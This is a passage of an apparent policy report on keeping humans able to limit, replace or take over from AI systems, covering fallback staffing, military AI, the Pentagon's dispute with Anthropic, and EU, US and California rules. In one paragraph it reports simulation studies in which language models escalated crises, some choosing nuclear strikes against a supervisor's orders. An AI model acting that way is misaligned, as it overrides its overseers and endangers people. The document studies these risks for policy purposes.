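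Companies compete for workers as well as on price, so a company that pays to keep its people in practice may lose them to a rival that didn't. In an example by Singh and colleagues, two identical firms draw on the same pool of workers. Each firm would rather leave the training to the other, because the one that builds the workers' skills earns 7.47 per worker, in the model's units, while the one that leaves the work to AI earns 7.73 and later benefits from its rival's training.

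But workers also care about what they learn, and if they choose employers partly on that basis, a company can attract them by giving them real work. Mobility can then increase practice instead of reducing it. Singh and colleagues find that companies trying to attract workers this way focus on the more skilled, whereas companies that only want a fallback focus on the least skilled, who have the most to learn. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily people change jobs to build their skills, and the model cannot determine this.

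### What regular practice would require

Rules in two American industries give some idea of how much practice a standby team might need. A reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

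Suppose the manufacturer adopts the reactor operators' rule and has each of its two standby buyers spend seven days a quarter placing real orders without AI. That makes 56 days of practice a year between them. If each buyer handles $400,000 of orders a day and pays 0.5 per cent more than the AI system would, the practice costs $112,000 a year, more than half of the buyers' combined salaries of $200,000. A manager looking for savings could cancel the practice without dismissing anybody, so the staff list would not show the cut.

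Counting days is only a start. Gan and Gan suggest setting the amount of practice by how many errors staff must be able to catch unaided, and then testing whether they can. The manufacturer could plant faulty orders, as it might to test its approvers, but with the AI switched off. It also has to count how many sound orders the buyers reject, since a buyer who rejects everything will catch every fault. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound orders would reveal a collapse in skill, but Gan and Gan calculate that it is too small to detect a gradual loss over one period.

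A poor result can also mean either that people can no longer find errors or that they have stopped trying because the AI rarely makes any, a distinction Heydari draws. If the buyers do much better when the company offers a bonus for each fault, they need a reason to pay attention more than they need training. Measuring only how much the AI helps would miss both problems. In Heydari's example, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the AI's apparent contribution rises from 10 points to 15 even though both scores have fallen.

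The manufacturer also needs successors for its standby buyers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that beginners in many fields learn through the simple, repetitive tasks that organisations delegate to AI first. They propose giving junior staff some work because it is just beyond their current ability, even if an AI system would finish it sooner. The manufacturer could give a trainee the small orders that its purchasing system handles most easily, and have the standby buyers check the trainee's work.

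Staff who have lost some skill can still catch more errors if the company lets them be cautious and flag more work. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the checker fails, the team that had the best checker catches 21.5 per cent of errors if it can wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, and 50.6 per cent if it can wrongly flag 20 per cent. The manufacturer could plan for the extra flags by deciding in advance which orders can wait a week and keeping enough stock to cover the delay.

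It would then have to try the plan with the purchasing system switched off. A quiet week in spring would be the least disruptive time, but the buyers would learn more in August, when one supplier runs short and they need to know whom else to call.

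## What military and geopolitical rivalry does to limits on AI

Military rivalry can push states to delegate more to AI, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, but it also gives them a reason of their own to keep people who can take over. An army may have to manage without its AI systems when an enemy disables them, whereas the manufacturer can choose when to test its standby buyers.

### Fear of what a rival has hidden

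State leaders have reason to act on even a small chance of falling behind, because a state may never recover from losing a war, whereas a company that loses orders in one quarter can loosen its spending cap in the next. In November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

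States also hide what their weapons can do, and no regulator has authority over them. A large enough fine could deter both companies in the two-firm example, but nobody can collect one from a great power. The main penalty a great power faces is its rival's response, and the rival can respond only to what it knows about.

An invented example shows what secrecy does. Two countries each require an officer to approve every launch of a certain missile. A country that removes the officer runs a greater risk of starting a war by accident, an expected loss of 10 a year. Keeping the officer costs nothing if the rival does the same, but 40 a year if the rival has secretly automated, because the rival's forces would react faster. If p is the chance that the rival has automated, a country does better to automate when

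p × 40 > 10, or p > 25 per cent

Both countries would prefer that both keep their officers, yet each might automate because it wrongly suspects the other of doing so. Firms A and B gained by dropping their safeguards whatever the other did, but these two countries would keep their officers if each had reliable information about the other. However, the example assumes that automation gives no advantage over a rival that still waits for approval. If a fast automated attack could win a war outright, each country would be tempted to automate even if it knew the other had not.

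### How long an officer has to decide

The pressure on an authority cap depends on how much time there is to decide. Suppose a warship detects missiles 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which gives its crew 100 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each interception, they can approve only five, so half of a salvo of ten would get through. If the missiles were three times as fast, the officer would have time to approve only one.

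The navy could keep a cap by changing what the officer approves. Before the attack, the officer could authorise the system to shoot down missiles in a given area for the next hour, and forbid it to fire at aircraft or ships. This adds no delay when the missiles arrive, but nobody could correct the system if it mistook an aircraft for a missile.

Decisions to start an operation usually allow more time than close defence does. If officers spend six hours planning an air strike, a ten-minute approval adds less than 3 per cent to that time. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to automate close defence than to automate the decision to attack.

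A commander can keep that decision but lose the ability to judge it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces. The strategy's three parts are sense, make sense and act. AI mainly serves the second, organising and analysing incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also calls for bringing nuclear command and communications into the network. A commander who sees only the system's summary could be like the programmers who approved dangerous commands, formally in charge but poorly placed to object.

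Armed forces have a selfish reason to resist this, because an AI system might start a war its own side did not want. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which five language models played military or foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were simulations with models that developers have since replaced, so they cannot show how likely a current system is to escalate, but they do show why a general might want to keep the final decision even if it slows an attack.

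The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring more autonomous and robotic systems into the US armed forces, also emphasizes speed. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Army Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He was complaining about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment, not how long officers take to approve a strike. But he also plans to test autonomous systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, which would leave less time to learn what a system does before soldiers depend on it.

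### Changing systems during a war

An army fighting an inventive enemy has to change its equipment often, whether or not it worries about influence accumulation. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt as fast as possible rather than to find one winning type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). But an army could update its drones every month and keep the same supplier, records and command software for ten years, so this pressure may favour rotation less than it seems to.

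Command software is harder to change because so many people depend on it. Suppose a new system reduces each unit to 70 per cent of its normal effectiveness for ten days while its staff learn to use it. If every unit changes at once, the army is at 70 per cent for ten days. If a fifth change at a time, the army is at 94 per cent for 50 days. The total loss is the same, but the enemy never has a chance to attack while every unit is weakened. But units would be using two different systems for seven weeks and might struggle to share information.

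Commanders would still want to postpone replacing an AI system during a battle, with better reason than Singapore's officials had for suspending auditor rotation in a financial crisis. In a long war, they might postpone it for years while the army grew more dependent on the system. To avoid that, an army could replace each unit's system when the unit leaves the front to rest.

### Jamming and sabotage

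For the payments company, a second AI supplier was a cheap substitute for standby staff because the two suppliers would rarely fail at the same time. An army's enemy would try to disable both at once. If each year carried a 2 per cent chance of a war in which the enemy disabled both systems for ten days, the army would have neither system for an average of 0.2 days a year, or nearly five hours, all of it when the army most needed them.

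This makes trained people worth much more to an army than to the payments company. The army also gets most of the benefit itself, while half the benefit of the company's standby team went to its customers. Even a state that cared only about winning would have a reason to keep people who could fight without AI.

Some strategists expect sabotage even in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Such attacks would probably target the development of new models, but they could also damage data centres that armed forces use.

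Jamming gives states a reason to loosen authority caps. If an enemy cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone can continue its attack only if it can choose its own target. A state that fears jamming might therefore buy more autonomous weapons, even as it trains more soldiers to work without AI.

The United States has not decided how far to protect human skills as its armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve these skills, along with human judgment and accountability, and that neither had passed by late November. Hegseth's plan includes new career paths for soldiers who specialise in autonomous warfare. These soldiers will be useful as fallback staff only if they also practise with the autonomous systems switched off.

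### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when a supplier tries to limit how a military uses AI. The US military was already using Claude on classified systems at the start of 2026, reportedly including in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which cites Al Jazeera. In February, Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove restrictions from its terms of use. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

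Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using its products in military work. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has assessed that figure.

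Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts and won only one of the cases.

| | Title 10 decision | Procurement security decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose interference the law covers** | An adversary's | Any person's |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
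| **Position in late November** | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing before the full court |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about limits on AI, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The appeals court applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic's training could constrain military operations, even if the company could not reach the model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers'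 questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The dissenting judge would have required proof of malicious intent.

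On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, the request was apparently still pending and the exclusion still applied.

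The break also shows how hard it can be to replace a system in wartime. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, nearly seven months after it declared the company a risk. Contracts and paperwork may explain some of that time. By 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". Replacement was possible, but nobody has published what it cost or how well the substitutes work.

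### Limits on the customer and limits on the AI

Of Anthropic's two restrictions, only the ban on fully autonomous weapons works as an authority cap set by the supplier, because it limits what the AI may decide. The ban on mass surveillance limits what the customer may do, and would apply even if an official approved every search. In November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms limit the customer too, since an officer could approve every action and still break them.

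The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes concerned who sets the limits. It does not prove that the Pentagon meant to let Claude choose targets, because the Pentagon could require human approval for every strike and still reject Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon also had reason to worry that relying on a model its supplier can restrict would give that supplier power over military operations, much as the purchasing system's supplier gained power over the manufacturer. And an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But these are reasons to set limits in law, such as those Kelly proposed, rather than to have no limits.

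Anthropic kept its restrictions although it says they cost it billions, which is evidence against the prediction that companies will always drop limits under pressure. But its ban on autonomous weapons fails the test of coverage because it does not bind rival suppliers, and it no longer restrains the Pentagon, which can use those that accept the Pentagon's terms. The appeals ruling will also discourage other suppliers from imposing similar restrictions. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the government may now be able to use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier that insists on a cap could then lose its own contract and its sales to other military contractors.

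### What Trump and Xi agreed

Governments can also agree on limits with each other. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

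Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries.

The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could apply to chatbots as well as missiles, so it shows that China accepts the general principle, but not that it has promised to limit any particular weapon.

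Even Bessent's version would allow an officer to launch a thousand drones that each pick their own target, because the officer has been involved in the operation. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) similarly describes autonomous weapons as ones that a person activates but may not know what they will hit, or when and where. The agreement therefore seems to limit who may start a major operation but leave open who chooses the targets. States give up fairly little by accepting such a limit, because the decision to start an operation, unlike the choice of targets, usually allows time for approval.

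Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the day after the meeting but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The announcement is a change of position, since he had previously resisted such rules. It does not yet bind either leader, because neither would face a penalty for changing his mind.

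### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations talks have involved many more countries and moved slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules should be binding.

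Campaigners wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to states that use the convention's consensus rule to block progress. It also quotes an Amnesty International official who wanted states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Fear of entrenchment is also the reason for rotation and fallback staffing.

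The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

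The talks are evidence that most governments want limits on which decisions may be left to autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence that the limits will hold. A rule must cover the states most able to build these weapons, and any of them can delay or weaken it because the talks require consensus. The slow pace also helps states that want to deploy first, since armies will have had two more years to build autonomous weapons into their plans by the time the experts finish.

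### Could anyone check?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control is still worth pursuing because rivals can share an interest in avoiding war. They want it to address risks such as sudden escalation, AI systems that only pretend to share human aims, and gradual disempowerment. Nuclear treaties reduced comparable dangers between enemies who did not trust each other. But Fujimoto and Benz think today's arms control is unprepared for AI, and they want AI researchers to help develop ways to check compliance.

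The nuclear treaties relied on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Two air defence batteries might also look identical even if only one waits for an officer's approval. The difference is in their software, and a technician might remove the approval step minutes after the inspectors leave.

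Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable test for AI. Research on the internal workings of models has not produced evidence that experts on all sides would accept. They also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead the work, AI needs less physical infrastructure, and it changes so fast that an agreement may be outdated by the time negotiators finish it. A rule about who approves a strike would stay relevant longer than a rule about particular models, but it would be no easier to check.

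Outside observers would probably learn little about how armed forces use AI. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models the most reliable trace of what AI systems are doing, and warn that outsiders see less when an organisation runs a system on its own machines. Armed forces have good reasons to run their systems this way. Budgets and procurement records would help only where a government publishes its military spending in detail.

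Imperfect inspection can still help. In the missile example, a country automates if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival has done so, so it will automate at 30 per cent. Suppose inspectors would discover a hidden automated system half the time, and they find nothing. The chance falls to about 18 per cent, and the country keeps its officers. But if the loss from facing a faster rival were 100 a year instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and inspectors would have to discover about three quarters of hidden systems. Inspection would therefore need to be most reliable where speed matters most, which is also where an approval step takes longest to demonstrate and can be removed most quickly.

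Reaction times could expose some violations. If a battery fires at 50 separate targets in ten seconds, no officer approved each shot. But a slow response in a demonstration would not prove that an officer normally approves each shot, because the operators could have slowed the system down for the visitors.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and that countries could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The planned US–China exchange of testing methods and the incident channel are two such measures. They could prevent one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but they would not show whether an officer still approves each launch.

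Fallback staffing would be easier to check than an approval step. Observers could count the crews at a command post and watch them run it for a day with the AI switched off. States might refuse to admit observers, because those from a rival state would also see any weaknesses in the crews' performance.

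## How regulation and procurement rules have held up

Governments have more power over companies at home than over each other. Trump and Xi can agree that a person should be involved in any major military operation, but neither can fine the other for breaking the agreement. A government can inspect a domestic company, fine it or refuse to buy from it, and can treat its rivals the same way. Several governments now have rules that protect rotation, authority caps or fallback staffing, though mostly for other reasons, such as treating workers fairly or keeping banks running.

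### Europe postpones its oversight duty

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and parts of products that EU safety laws already cover. The duties include risk management, record-keeping, registration and human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

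A duty to oversee an AI system is looser than a cap on its authority, because a person can oversee a system by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A bank might therefore comply by assigning an employee who can overrule the system's credit decisions but almost never does. National authorities can inspect the developer's records, but records alone would not show whether that employee was paying attention.

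The EU AI Act covers foreign developers that sell AI in the EU, so a company that wants European customers cannot avoid the Act by moving abroad. But ordinary purchasing is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the manufacturer's purchasing system, however much the manufacturer depended on it.

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists these as delays of 16 and 12 months.

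The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the amendment aims to simplify the Act, reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged problems with implementation. The wish for a lighter burden could come from fear of losing business to less regulated rivals. But regulators and companies that weren't ready would also have wanted a delay, so the postponement is only weak evidence that competition is eroding the Act's limits.

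The same law made part of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI* also points out that the amendment cancelled nothing already in force. The duties that lawmakers delayed had not yet taken effect.

A postponement can weaken a rule even if the new date holds. Suppose a company that prepares at the last minute pays €100,000 more than one that starts early if the deadline stands, but saves €50,000 if lawmakers postpone it. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is above two thirds. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 now have reason to think another postponement more likely, and some will wait. After Google postponed the retirement of an AI model, software developers likewise did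 not hurry to meet the second date.

### California limits dismissal by software

California's No Robo Bosses Act comes closer to an authority cap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and from 1 July 2027 it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law also covers public employers and could apply to attendance trackers and productivity scores as well as to more advanced AI.

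The state labour commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. Workers can help them find violations, because an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to dismiss someone has to tell that worker so in writing, and the worker can ask for a description of the data used. The notice therefore alerts the person with the strongest reason to complain that there may have been a violation. A supplier that lost the manufacturer's business because of a biased purchasing system would receive no such notice.

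A cap that requires a manager to check each dismissal an automated system recommends costs a large employer little. Suppose the employer dismisses 300 people a year on the system's advice, and a manager paid $60 an hour spends two hours checking each case. The checks cost $36,000 a year, so a competitor in another state that skipped them would save too little to win customers. Competition would put much more pressure on a cap that required people to check thousands of orders a day.

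The law Newsom signed is much narrower than the version he vetoed in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) describes his veto letter, in which he objected to notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy rules would deal with the problem. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and required employers to notify workers before using most of these tools, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

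The narrower version makes sense as protection against unfair dismissal, but it does less to prevent AI systems from accumulating influence. An AI system that chooses whom to hire and promote can shape a company's staff for decades, and it would rarely need to dismiss anyone. If it favoured managers who trusted its advice, the people responsible for limiting the system would gradually become less inclined to do so. This law would not stop an employer from leaving hiring and promotion entirely to AI.

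The law also lets employers comply in form only. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reported that the human reviewer has to supply separate evidence, but the wording quoted in the National Law Review lets the reviewer use the same data as the automated system. If a broken scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for 40 minutes, a reviewer who reads the scanner's log will confirm the mistake. A witness could correct it, but the employer can choose which evidence to consult. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might call a score one factor among several and skip the corroboration.

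From January 2027, a separate law that Newsom signed will require employers in California that announce a mass layoff caused substantially by automation to state how many people it affects, which tasks they are automating and what kind of technology will do them. The state will publish summaries. The disclosures could show regulators where employers are losing the people who know how to do a job, though the law does not require anyone to keep fallback staff.

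### What a tested exit plan involves

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, protects their ability to replace a technology supplier. Under Article 28 (reproduced in Springlex, 2022), a firm must be able to end the contract for a service that supports a critical or important function without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients worse service. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and periodically test and review the plan. A related article, quoted by the compliance company Unified Compliance, requires contracts to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

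In the *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* from Orbiq, a company that sells compliance software, the firm making the plan describes how it would keep the work going during the change, for example by offering a reduced service or doing some of the work by hand. It also estimates the cost and the weeks of staff time, identifies people whose absence would delay the move, and lists times of year to avoid. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* says the practical test is whether the firm can make the change without interrupting the function for longer than the firm can tolerate. It warns that lawyers often finish their part well before the operations staff have a realistic timetable.

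Suppose a bank rents an AI system that decides which payments to hold on suspicion of fraud. The contract promises six months of help with moving to another system. In a rehearsal, staff discover that converting the records and adjusting a new system would take nine months, and that with the current system switched off they can check only 40 per cent of suspicious payments by hand. The bank could have met every paperwork deadline without learning that it needs a longer transition period and more trained analysts.

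The bank would need the analysts most if the supplier failed without warning or the bank stopped trusting the system, because it could not rely on the old system during a transition. An exit test can therefore show that a bank needs fallback staff, even though Article 28 sets no minimum staffing level. A bank could also satisfy the article by arranging for a second AI supplier to take over, without keeping anyone who understands the work.

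DORA covers digital services in general, so a rented AI system that supports a critical function should fall within it. It is much less clear whether supervisors have made any bank show that it could leave an AI supplier. An examiner used to reviewing data storage might check that the records arrived intact and that payments restarted on time, but not whether the new system had learned the old one's biases from those records. Article 28 applies to outside suppliers, so it would not require an exit plan for a fraud system that a bank built itself.

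An exit plan also doesn't limit how long a supplier can stay. DORA makes rotation practical but doesn't require it, so a bank with an excellent, regularly tested plan could keep the same AI system for twenty years.

### Two rules on minimum staffing

Some governments set minimum staffing levels in fields that have little to do with AI, such as nursing and aviation, and the history of those rules suggests how a requirement for fallback staffing might fare. The comparison is only an analogy, because nursing homes need their staff for everyday care, and the automation in airliners is older and does a narrower job than the AI systems companies now use.

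In May 2024, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set a national staffing minimum for nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid. A home with 100 residents would have had to provide 348 hours of nursing care a day, including at least 55 hours from registered nurses and 245 from nurse aides. It would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times.

Opponents defeated the rule before it was enforced. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). In 2025, federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down its main requirements, and the Texas court found that the health department had exceeded its legal powers. In July, Congress barred enforcement of these requirements through September 2034. CMS repealed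 them in December, effective February 2026.

CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) gives practical reasons as well as legal ones. Homes in rural and tribal areas said they could not recruit enough nurses and might have to close, even though the rule allowed exemptions. CMS cited a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses, and objected to imposing the same staffing minimums on places with very different labour markets and patients. The homes had an obvious interest in avoiding the expense, but a shortage would also limit how many nurses they could hire.

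The repeal restored an older minimum that Congress had written into law. A home must have a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day, and a full-time director of nursing, unless it has a waiver. A home with 100 residents therefore needs 8 hours of registered nurse time a day instead of 55, not counting the director's. Two other parts of the 2024 rule survived, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. Homes must still assess their own needs under the new procedure, and the public can still learn what share of Medicaid payments goes to care staff, but neither part requires a home to hire anyone.

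Europe has so far kept its rule that commercial flights need two pilots at the controls in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied for permission to let one pilot fly a large aircraft during the cruise while the other rests, according to Travel Tomorrow.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* set out plans for rules that would allow one pilot at the controls during cruise if this was at least as safe as having two. The agency had already commissioned research on the risks, including flight simulator experiments. EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with today's cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, has no colleague to catch mistakes, and sometimes needs to use the toilet. The resting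 pilot might also be too groggy to help after waking suddenly.

EASA moved its target date for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In the meantime, the agency wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots.

Pilots also lobbied to keep the rule. ALPA (2025), a North American pilots' union, takes credit for the lack of a formal proposal for one-pilot cruising at the latest assembly of the UN's aviation agency, but expects the idea to return. The union wants to protect its members' jobs, but the safety problems raised by the European research exist regardless of that interest.

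### Who has to prove what

Competition does not explain why the nursing home staffing rule fell and the airline rule lasted. Both rules covered rivals, so no nursing home or airline faced a local competitor that was free to ignore them. An outside commitment needs to cover rivals, but the fall of the nursing home rule shows that this may not be enough.

One difference is that airlines already employed two pilots per flight, while many nursing homes would have had to find new nurses during a shortage. A fallback staffing rule for AI could resemble either case, depending on when lawmakers adopt it. If the manufacturer still has its two buyers, the rule only requires it to keep them. But if every company in the industry dismissed its buyers ten years earlier, employers will truthfully say that nobody is available, and the exemptions will begin with the companies that find hiring hardest.

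The burden of proof also fell on different parties. CMS had to defend a new requirement in court and before Congress, while in Europe those who wanted to remove the second pilot had to show that flights would be equally safe without one.

Showing that a change is no less safe can be extremely difficult when accidents are rare. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every five million flights. Airliners with one pilot would have to make 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no less safe. Airlines cannot make those flights while the rule requires two pilots, so critics of the rule have to rely on simulators and evidence from two-pilot flights.

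A law could put the same burden on companies that want fewer limits on AI. Before dismissing its standby buyers, the manufacturer would have to show that it could replace its purchasing system without them, and a year of punctual deliveries would not be enough to show this. But a useless rule would also be hard to remove. If better technology made two suppliers safer than two buyers, the company might keep paying the buyers' salaries for years while it gathered the evidence.

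### Human oversight inside US agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum limiting how US federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt a set of minimum practices for these systems or stop using them. The practices include training the people who oversee a system, making sure they can intervene, and giving those affected a way to appeal, as the National Law Review explains.

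Agencies have several ways to avoid the serious penalty of losing the system. OMB exempts small, temporary trials and intelligence agencies from the practices. An agency's own chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to confirm each waiver every year, report it to OMB and normally publish the reasons.

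The second ground for a waiver could exempt the systems that most need limits. If a system handles every benefit claim in the country, an agency's AI officer can easily argue that extra oversight would impede critical work, because any delay would affect millions of people. That argument would be much harder to make for a chatbot the agency could easily do without. An agency's dependence on a system would thus become a reason to supervise it less. The manufacturer would make a similar mistake if it let departments postpone any replacement that disrupted their work.

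When the deadline passed, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA, the Labor Department and the State Department, had met the requirements. Others were still working on them or had reclassified some uses of AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

An agency may reclassify a system for a legitimate reason, such as having called it high-impact as a precaution and later finding that staff barely used the output. But the minimum practices stop applying whether the reason is legitimate or not, so the number of compliant systems is hard to interpret without the number that left the category. OMB requires a published summary of each such decision, which gives outsiders a chance to judge the reasons. It matters more whether agencies that missed the deadline stopped using their systems. If withdrawal has only been threatened, the rule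 may not survive the first agency that refuses to give up useful software.

### Buying systems that an agency can replace

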